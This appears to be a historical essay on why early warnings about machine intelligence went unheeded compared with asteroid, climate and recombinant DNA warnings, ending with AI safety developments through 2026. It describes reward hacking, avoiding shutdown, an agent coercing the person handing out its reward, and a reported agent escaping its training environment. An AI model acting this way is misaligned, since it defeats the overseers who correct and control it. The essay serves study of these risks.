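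Assessing the asteroid threat was a cheap first step that didn't require knowing how to deflect an asteroid. Sagan and Ostro (1994) thought an object 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, and they called better assessment worthwhile partly because it was "so cheap". It also gave astronomers more of the work they already liked doing. They had powerful allies too. The US Air Force paid for one of the most productive searches, and the subtitle of Mellor's *Colliding Worlds* (2007) suggests that asteroid research helped to legitimize the idea of war in space.

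Ridicule may still have caused some delay. NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981, but Congress did not ask for a plan until ten years later. A crater and a budget of $50 million eventually overcame the ridicule. Stigma seems to do lasting harm mainly when those who raise an alarm have little evidence, and then it is hard to distinguish from ordinary doubt.

Wiener and Good had no physical evidence comparable to an asteroid crater. No machine had escaped control on a scale that mattered, and nobody could say how many dangerous machines there might be or what share of them a given sum would make safe. There were inexpensive first steps, such as Good's association or the research on program-understanding programs that Michie's group suggested in 1972, but no figures to show officials what these would achieve. The two cases also differ because a search for asteroids threatened no one's business,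 while a serious inquiry into intelligent machines might have concluded that AI researchers should stop.

Autonomous weapons have received diplomatic attention even though few subjects have a stronger link with films and campaigners themselves call them "killer robots". Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) reports that delegates from 87 countries discussed them at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that May. Human Rights Watch (2025) even began its case for a treaty with the Mechanical Hound from Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, and by then more than 120 countries had called for such a treaty. The campaign is not a warning about loss of control, since these weapons mostly threaten people by doing what their owners want. But it had an advantage that I. J. Good lacked in 1965, because armed drones were already in use and diplomats did not have to imagine them.

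## Two warnings that built institutions: climate and recombinant DNA

The first warnings about climate change and recombinant DNA came before anyone could point to a danger as visible as an armed drone. In 1957 nobody could show that burning coal and oil had changed the climate, and in 1974 no engineered bacterium had made anyone ill. Yet both warnings reached the upper levels of response. Governments set up a permanent panel on climate change, and molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments. These events overlapped in time with the work of Wiener, Good and Michie and involved a few of the same people, so comparing them with the warnings about machines helps show what those warnings lacked.

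### Revelle, Suess and Keeling

By the early 1900s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius and the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin had each proposed that changes in carbon dioxide could alter the climate. The gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation from the ground, which keeps the lower air warmer. Few scientists worried, because they usually assumed that the oceans would absorb most of the carbon dioxide people added.

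Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, examined this assumption in a 1957 paper. Suess had found a way to trace carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Air contains a little radioactive carbon-14, but coal and oil are so old that theirs has decayed, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air and in growing trees. Revelle and Suess calculated that a molecule of carbon dioxide spends only about ten years in the air before the sea takes it up, but the chemistry of seawater limits how much extra gas the sea can hold. According to a later estimate, the pressure of carbon dioxide has to rise by 12.5% for the water to hold 1% more. The surface layer therefore takes up only a modest share, and the deep ocean mixes with it very slowly.

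Shortly before the paper appeared, Time's *One Big Greenhouse* explained that warming might melt the ice caps and flood the coasts, but added that Revelle "has not reached the stage of warning against this catastrophe". He and his colleagues planned to keep measuring. Wiener, by contrast, warned the public for more than a decade without proposing anything to measure.

The measurements began during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientific unions coordinated observations around the world and governments paid for them. Charles Keeling, a chemist at Scripps, had instruments installed at a Weather Bureau station on Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the American base at the South Pole, both far from factories. About 15,000 measurements over five years showed that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air was rising by 0.23% a year. People were burning enough fuel to raise it by 0.45%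 a year, so about half of the added gas was staying in the air.

Few of those who paid for this research had to believe in dangerous warming. The armed services wanted to understand the oceans and the atmosphere for their own purposes. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act* (Oreskes, 2023) includes the Air Force, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Ford Motor Company and weather-modification research in its history of the subject. But the support was fragile, and budget cuts stopped the Mauna Loa record for a few months in 1964.

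### The 1965 report

President Johnson released the first official assessment in November 1965, the year Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines. *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, by the President's Science Advisory Committee, covered pollution of every kind, from sewage to pesticides. Revelle, Keeling and three others wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide, which they called "the invisible pollutant".

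They began with fuel statistics. If fuel use stayed at the 1959 rate, and half the carbon dioxide released stayed in the air, its concentration would rise by about 14% by 2000. If consumption grew by 5% a year, as it had recently, the rise would be close to 30%. They settled on an estimate of 25% above the nineteenth-century level, which was slightly too low. A published calculation suggested that this would warm the surface by 0.6 °C to 4 °C, depending on how much extra water vapour the warmer air held.

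The panel admitted that "even today" nobody could usefully predict the size or nature of the effects on climate. The world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40% of the increase in carbon dioxide from fuel had occurred in those years. The panel concluded that other processes had at least partly masked the effect of the carbon dioxide. The measurements of the gas itself were hard to dispute, even for a critic who considered this explanation an excuse, and the Weather Bureau was already building better models of the atmosphere.

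The panel also asked for very little. It wanted the Weather Bureau to continue measuring carbon dioxide for at least several decades and scientists to study how the oceans and living things absorb it. It did not suggest burning less fuel, and its one bold idea was to spread tiny reflecting particles on the sea, which might increase the Earth's reflectivity by 1% for about $500 million a year.

John Pierce of Bell Labs, the AI sceptic who was then chairing the committee on machine translation, was a member of the committee that issued this report. The appendix may not have persuaded him, but he was evidently willing to put his name to a report that included a speculative warning about the year 2000. That warning was based on a measured trend, unlike Good's forecast for the same year, which depended on his judgement of how soon somebody would make an invention.

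Keeling later quoted the appendix's best-known sentence, that man is "unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment", but mistakenly credited it to the 1957 paper, where Revelle and Suess had written something similar. The mistake makes the 1957 paper sound a little more like the official warning that followed it.

### From the Charney report to the IPCC

By 1979 scientists had computer models that divided the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculated how air, heat and moisture moved through it. The White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable they were. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, and eight colleagues met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts.

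The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) assumed that carbon dioxide would double and estimated how the climate would respond. It did not forecast how much fuel people would burn, because the panel did not consider itself competent to do so. It put the most probable warming near 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. The calculation in the 1965 report, extended to a doubling in the way suggested there, would have given anything from about 2 °C to 12 °C.

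Other scientists could check the Charney group's reasoning. Extra carbon dioxide warms the air, warmer air holds more water vapour, and water vapour absorbs more infrared radiation. The group looked for effects that might cancel this out, such as more low cloud, and found none strong enough. It also noted that the oceans could absorb heat and delay the visible warming by decades, so by the time anybody felt a clear change, a much larger one might be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that commissioned the study, wrote in the foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." McCarthy had wanted to postpone decisions about intelligent machines until researchers understood them better, whereas the Charney group could explain from physics why it was risky to postpone decisions about the climate.

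Existing organisations then took over much of the work. The US Congress asked the academy for a fuller study in 1980. A second National Academies assessment of the climate models mentions a meeting at Villach, Austria, under the World Meteorological Organization, the international council of scientific unions and the United Nations Environment Programme. Experts there drafted a document meant to guide research in many countries. These bodies already had an international community of experts to consult, because weather services had exchanged data across borders for a century.

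On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and a heat wave, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the warming trend was not a chance fluctuation. His testimony made front pages and brought the subject public attention. He had been involved since at least 1979, when the Charney group used unpublished results from his model. Later in 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with Bert Bolin, a member of the Charney group, as its first chair. The two organizations had begun planning such a body in 1987, so Hansen's testimony cannot have prompted them to create it.

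It took 31 years to get from Revelle and Suess's paper to the IPCC, even though each step had evidence or resources that helped lead to the next. Revelle and Suess had a chemical argument, and Keeling had a quantity he could measure and funding from the International Geophysical Year. The 1965 panel had Keeling's figures, Charney had models that weather forecasters also needed, and the founders of the IPCC had organisations with staff and member governments.

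### A letter and a pause

The biologists moved much faster. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals. The next step would have been to put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into living *E. coli*. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns and that Berg gave up the experiment after talking to colleagues.

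In June 1973, at a Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from almost any two organisms. A majority of those present voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences that they were worried. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), drafted a letter in which they called some of the new hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and asked for a study committee. A colleague who saw the draft thought even this was too strong, because nobody knew whether there was any hazard.

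The academy appointed a committee under Berg, which published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* on 26 July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria an ability to make toxins, or a combination of antibiotic resistances, that they did not have in nature. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee warned that a dangerous gene might spread widely, because *E. coli* lives in people's intestines and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. It acknowledged that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

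According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everybody observed the pause. About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end it.

The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most of the work should resume with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle, that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks, in laboratories kept at low air pressure so that nothing drifted out, and shower whenever they left. As a biological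 barrier, they would use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory, which might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976, and scientists who wanted its funding had to follow them. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as no illness appeared, and by 2015, Grace writes, they placed few constraints on research.

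### Why the biologists restrained themselves

Biologists observed the pause partly out of conscience, but also because it required little sacrifice. It covered only two types of experiment, and the committee had asked for a meeting early the next year to review it. Nobody had to give up a career or admit that the whole field was a mistake. The scientists, their students and their technicians were also the people most exposed, because they would be handling the bacteria. The scientists were used to thinking about infection, and many had attended an earlier Asilomar meeting on the hazards of working with tumour viruses.

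The scientists' prestige helped. Grace notes that three of the conference's five organisers later won Nobel Prizes, and quotes a historian who said the signers of the 1974 letter read like a "Who's Who" of the field. A young biologist who ignored them would have been defying the people who reviewed grants and papers. But the experts did not all agree. James Watson signed the letter and soon regretted it. At Asilomar he voted against the final document, as did Stanley Cohen, another signer, and Joshua Lederberg, who reviewed Weizenbaum's book a year later.

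Self-interest also pushed the scientists at the meeting towards caution. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had said "there would be others who would step in" if the scientists did not take the lead. Grace lists legal liability and the prospect of legislation among the factors that seem to have mattered. These pressures can help explain why the scientists accepted strict rules in February 1975. But the pause had already lasted seven months by then, so fear of outside control probably did more to shape the rules than to start the pause.

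Commerce did not prevent restraint either. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes. An experiment that put frog genes into bacteria raised both. Stanford applied for a patent on the method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Fiction does not seem to have prevented restraint, although *The Andromeda Strain* had made escaped microbes a subject for thrillers only a few years before.

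### A narrow agenda

Critics of Asilomar have long objected that scientists decided which questions counted. The organisers explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of the new techniques. That left laboratory accidents, a problem that laboratory scientists could plausibly claim to solve. Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls being one of only five nonscientists invited to take part. The legal scholar Roger Dworkin expressed the difficulty in the title of his 1978 article, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, since a town meeting is supposed to be open to everybody who will live with the result.

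The criticism has grown as later scientists have held the meeting up as a model. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* calls this model "Asilomar-in-memory", a myth that hinders rethinking how science and democracy should work together. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, biological weapons were part of one of the five themes, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). The organisers had evidently decided not to repeat the 1975 meeting's exclusion of the subject. That exclusion had left a real gap, because at about the time of the original conference the Soviet Union was starting a large secret weapons programme that tried to use genetic engineering. Still, David Baltimore, one of the 1975 organisers, told Grace's institute that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

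If the scientists kept the agenda narrow to avoid outside control, they only partly succeeded. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some research at Harvard and MIT. According to the magazine Distillations, legislators wanted to control the research, activists wanted to ban it, and the controversy consumed Berg so much in 1977 that he hardly had time for science. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response". But Congress passed none of the bills to regulate the research, and the NIH guidelines survived.

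The narrow agenda was also a large part of why the warning got a response. About 150 scientists could agree in a few days on safety precautions such as air locks, but they could not have agreed that quickly on whether to redesign human beings. Charney's group had similarly refused to discuss how much fuel people would burn. Good's monograph and Michie's meeting at Villa Serbelloni did not limit their topics in this way.

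### Machine intelligence by comparison

Five conditions might explain why these two warnings had more effect than the warnings about machines. The table compares the warnings on each condition for the period when Wiener, Good and Michie were active.

| Condition | Climate | Recombinant DNA | Machine intelligence, 1950–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable signal | Carbon dioxide in the air, from 1958 | None; no known illness | None that anyone tracked |
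| Agreed theory | Physics of radiation; amount of warming uncertain | Known route of spread; likelihood unknown | Experts disagreed on whether machines could escape control at all |
| Nearness of the hazard | Decades | Months | Anywhere from a few years to centuries |
| Existing organisations | Weather services, scientific unions, academies | NIH and academies | Academies and ARPA, but nobody asked them to study control |
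| Modest first step | Keep measuring | Postpone two types of experiment | Start an association; build tools for understanding programs |

A measurable signal helped climate scientists, as a crater helped those who warned about asteroids, but the biologists managed without one, admitting in 1974 that they had no evidence of harm. A hazard also does not have to be near. The 1965 climate panel was looking 35 years ahead, further than Minsky's deadline for artificial intelligence. A warning may need either a trend that anybody can check or a danger so close that somebody has to decide what to do next month. The warning about machines had neither. Two cases cannot prove this rule, but they make it hard to argue that either condition is essential by itself.

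Agreement on theory mattered less than it first seems. Estimates of warming in 1965 differed by a factor of more than six, and biologists could only guess how likely an accident was. But experts in both fields agreed on the steps by which harm would happen, from fuel to gas to heat, or from a laboratory bacterium to the gut to other bacteria, and argued about the size of each step. Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether the first step was possible, and no experiment they proposed would have settled it.

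The biologists were not obviously more worried than the AI researchers. A majority at the Gordon Conference voted for the letter, and about half of the computer scientists who answered Michie's question on takeover in effect expressed concern too. But takeover had no date, so the computer scientists could worry without feeling any need to act. A biologist who worried in 1973 had a particular experiment to postpone, and the people planning it were in the same room.

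People worried about AI had at least one organisation to turn to, the National Academy of Sciences. Berg's committee, Charney's group and Pierce's committee on machine translation all worked under the academy or its research council. The academy could therefore judge a question about intelligent machines, and had done so in 1966. The participants at Villa Serbelloni could have sent it a letter like Singer and Söll's, but did not.

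Such an organisation could have done less about AI. The NIH could refuse money to a laboratory without the right equipment, and an inspector could see whether the air lock was there. ARPA could also have refused money to the AI laboratories it funded, but nobody could have written down what a safe program looked like. A committee on control in the 1970s could have recommended little except research. That would still have been more than what happened, and the 1965 panel recommended only research for carbon dioxide, apart from its reflecting particles.

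### Two objections

Climate change may seem a strange example of a warning that people heeded. Emissions have kept growing, and in 2019 the World Economic Forum published *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act*. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 334 parts per million when Charney's group met to about 350 when governments founded the IPCC and more than 420 now. If the purpose of a warning is to prevent harm, this one has largely failed so far.

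The objection is right about restriction, the highest level of response, but it doesn't explain why the early warnings about machines did not even lead to research for decades. Climate science had a continuous record of measurements, laboratories full of specialists and an international panel long before governments agreed to limit emissions. Research and restriction seem to depend on different things. Research is cheap and scientists enjoy it, while cutting emissions imposes costs on almost every industry and household. The biologists agreed on restrictions within about a year of their first letter because few people had to give anything up.

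By this standard, restricting AI would have been fairly easy in the 1960s. The leading laboratories depended on one or two funders, no industry relied on their programs, and most of the researchers knew each other. So high costs, which can explain why governments found it hard to limit fossil fuels, cannot explain why a few dozen AI researchers did not study whether their machines would stay under control.

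A more serious objection is that carbon dioxide and recombinant bacteria were real, while the ultraintelligent machine depended on an invention that nobody knew how to make. Power stations were already adding carbon dioxide to the air, and Boyer's method worked, so people had to predict only the effects. To assess Good's warning, they also had to predict the invention itself, and the history of failed forecasts shows how bad experts were at doing so.

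This explains much of the difference, but it exaggerates how concrete the other two hazards looked at the time. In 1965 the warming was a prediction, and recent temperatures had fallen slightly. In 1974 the organisms that Berg's committee feared did not exist, and as far as anyone knows the accidents it feared never happened. But in both cases there was a process that would produce the hazard unless somebody intervened. There was no such process for Good's machine in 1965, only a hope that research would succeed.

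The objection works less well against Wiener. His warning depended only on machines following their instructions faster than people could correct them, and automatic factories and military warning systems already existed. Somebody could have recorded occasions when such systems did what they were told but not what their owners wanted, and checked whether these became more common. From 1985, 21 years after Wiener's death, the computer scientist Peter Neumann ran an electronic forum that collected reports of computers causing harm or going wrong, but most of the cases were bugs, breakdowns and security failures.

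## What changed when the warnings began to be heeded

Fifteen years after Neumann started his forum, the well-known engineer Bill Joy published a warning much closer to Good's in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) said that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Joy traced his unease to a chance meeting in a hotel bar in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was predicting machines as intelligent as people.

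Most of the conditions that might explain the long neglect changed between 2000 and 2026, but in different years. If one of them had caused the neglect, attention should have risen soon after it changed.

### A famous engineer and a small institute

Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had co-chaired the US President's advisory committee on information technology. In July, Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz". Joy repeated his concerns on CNN and at the Aspen Institute. He wanted people to give up some lines of research, but no funder set up a programme on controlling machines in response.

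Unlike Wiener, Joy had not quarrelled with the military or his own industry, so his case is evidence against the idea that the warning only needed to come from someone well connected. The evidence is imperfect because he was not an AI researcher and wrote about three technologies at once.

In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, as Good had in 1965. Yudkowsky soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous unless its makers took great care over its goals, and the institute turned to that problem. Good had wished for such an association thirty years earlier. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which also studied the risk. By then there was a small, organised community with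 some money, but few AI researchers took part.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers, asked a panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members included Margaret Boden, who had written about the social effects of intelligent machines in the 1970s, and Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 call to arms. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, partly because of what the biologists had done there in 1975.

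The members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the group that studied these concerns suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report did not give those reasons. Some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, and members generally supported work on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. In 1972, Michie's group had likewise identified a useful line of research but made no plan to pursue it.

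The panel offers some support for the stigma explanation. Horvitz and Selman described fear of losing control as a concern of lay people, "fueled by popular novels and movies". But they also linked the lack of urgency to slow progress. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new technique, whereas AI scientists called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

### Machines begin to see

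Progress stopped being disappointing in 2012. In an annual contest called ImageNet, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, with five guesses from a thousand categories. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between its many layers. Its five guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Researchers soon trained similar networks to recognise speech and to play video games from the images on the screen. In March 2016 a program from Google DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

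In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had thought the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, the sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He gave several reasons, mainly that machine perception had finally started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had built methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was in front of it, and now they could connect those methods to a camera.

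Hardly anyone had expected this. The main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them before there was enough computing power and data to make them work. The surprise may have made people less confident that they would foresee the next advance.

Selman is a credible source because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, though he was reporting an impression, not a poll. He also saw that being worried did not lead people to agree on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments, but he thought it would be much harder to restrict general techniques such as face recognition. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors the main one.

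### A book, a meeting and the first grants

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He extended Good's argument and developed another from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. The book became a bestseller, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it to his followers online.

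In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, brought together AI researchers, economists and members of the existing safety community in Puerto Rico. Afterwards thousands of people signed an open letter in favour of research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was among the letter's leading supporters. Musk gave the institute $10 million. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in what was probably the first open grant competition in the subject, half a century after Good's paper.

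Funders offered money before most machine learning researchers had a clear problem to spend it on. This weakens the argument that nobody funded the work in earlier decades because it lacked a tractable problem.

### A robot, a box and a vase

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues). The paper defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and described five research problems by imagining how an office-cleaning robot might go wrong.

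The robot might do damage on the way to its goal (side effects), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). Its owner may be too busy to check its work often (scalable oversight). It might try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). And it might apply habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

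Side effects are one example of how the old worry became an experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes four steps but knocks over a vase, and the detour takes six. The direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so a robot that learns to maximise its score will break the vase. Its designer, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, did not specify everything he cared about.

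The designer could fine the robot 3 points for breaking the vase, but then he would need another fine for every other object in the room. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the surroundings:

score = task points − 3 × d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the room at the start, s is the room now, and d counts the objects other than the box that have changed. The direct route now scores 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 and the detour still scores 4, so the robot goes around the vase even though nobody mentioned it.

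This version has a serious fault. If somebody moves a chair while the robot is working, d counts the chair too, and the detour scores only 1. If the robot can put the chair back in two steps, doing so scores 2, so it will undo what the person did. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The person would have moved the chair anyway, so leaving it there doesn't count as a change, but putting it back does. The detour scores 4 again, and the robot leaves the chair alone.

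But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while holding a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan could count as something that never changes or as something that changes constantly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed testing penalties for side effects in a simulated room where vases were randomly rearranged each time, to see whether an agent could learn to avoid them without being explicitly told to. The next year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented a set of small test environments for this and related problems. Two standard learning programs learned to earn the reward they were given, but failed when that reward left out something the designer wanted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016 paper a landmark and described a method that avoided side effects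 "to some degree".

Twenty-two years after Weld and Etzioni worked on a similar problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested a possible reason these problems had "received so little study in the past". They argued that side effects are much more likely in a complex environment, and that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to cheat its reward function dangerously. By 2016, learning programs were already winning video games by exploiting glitches.

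"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also made the subject easier for a cautious researcher to take up. It said that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and took its examples from current methods. A student could now write a thesis on how to keep a robot from knocking over a vase without taking a position on human extinction. A close reader could still find the more alarming concern that if a person hands out the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it. McCarthy had made nearly the same point about a reward button in 1972.

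### Hinton's departure and the 2023 statement

Governments took longer to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, recalled that policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app and were hard to persuade to act. That began to change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let the public try a capable system.

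On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google after a decade there. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but he no longer believed this. He said he left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google. This supports the incentives explanation a little, since even one of the field's most honoured scientists felt freer to speak without an employer to think about.

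Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These executives were publicly warning that the machines their companies depended on building might kill everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial interest keeps people quiet. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken ciphers. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models.

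A backlash followed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei dated the peak of worry to 2023 and 2024 and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top, with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The warnings had evidently gained attention even though the stigma attached to them survived.

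### What researchers say in surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers on extreme risk. In 2016 and 2022 it asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects of AI that outperforms people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 it also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

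| Survey | People who took part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 352 | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 738 | Same | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 | Same, plus three questions on extinction or disempowerment | Medians of 5%, except one of 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (University College London) | More than 4,000 | Open question about risks | 3% named existential risk |
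| Leaders and thinkers in AI safety, February 2026 | 59 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the 2023 survey's finding is robust because differently worded questions got similar answers. The exception was a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, which had a median answer of 10%. That is only one way AI might cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome from any cause, yet the question about any cause had a median of 5%. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording.

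Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had served on its 2009 panel, objected more strongly. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in the 2023 survey, but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Only about one in seven invitees answered, and those who shared his objection may have been more likely to decline.

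The University College London survey let researchers name their own worries. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a second-hand account on a small website, says they mostly mentioned misinformation, job loss and surveillance. The headline overstates the finding, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name a more immediate problem first. The 59 people surveyed in 2026 are no more representative, since most had chosen to work on reducing the risk.

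About half of the computer scientists who answered Michie in 1972 saw a substantial or overwhelming risk of a takeover. His question was too different from later survey questions for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that researchers were much less worried then. The date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task did change quickly. The median estimate in 2023 was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the estimate in 2022.

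### Where things stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the warning had reached every level of response, though only barely the highest. People had noticed it and given reasoned replies, and research had become part of the work of the companies that build the machines. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had always spent a substantial fraction of its effort on studying and addressing the risks of AI, including the loss of control, and he pointed to its studies of its own models. The companies also had real misbehaviour to study. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had got out of the closed environment where it was being trained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

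Government institutions existed but were weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed its testing framework in August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the government asked companies to share previews of powerful models before release. Testing whether a model can hack helps evaluators judge whether it could escape, but does not show what it would try to do. Outsiders could not judge the tests. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

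On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described it as self-regulation, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Some legally binding rules existed elsewhere, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

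Anthropic was one of two companies that raised the question of restriction on 30 November. Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related projects. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws that would include speed limits on AI development.

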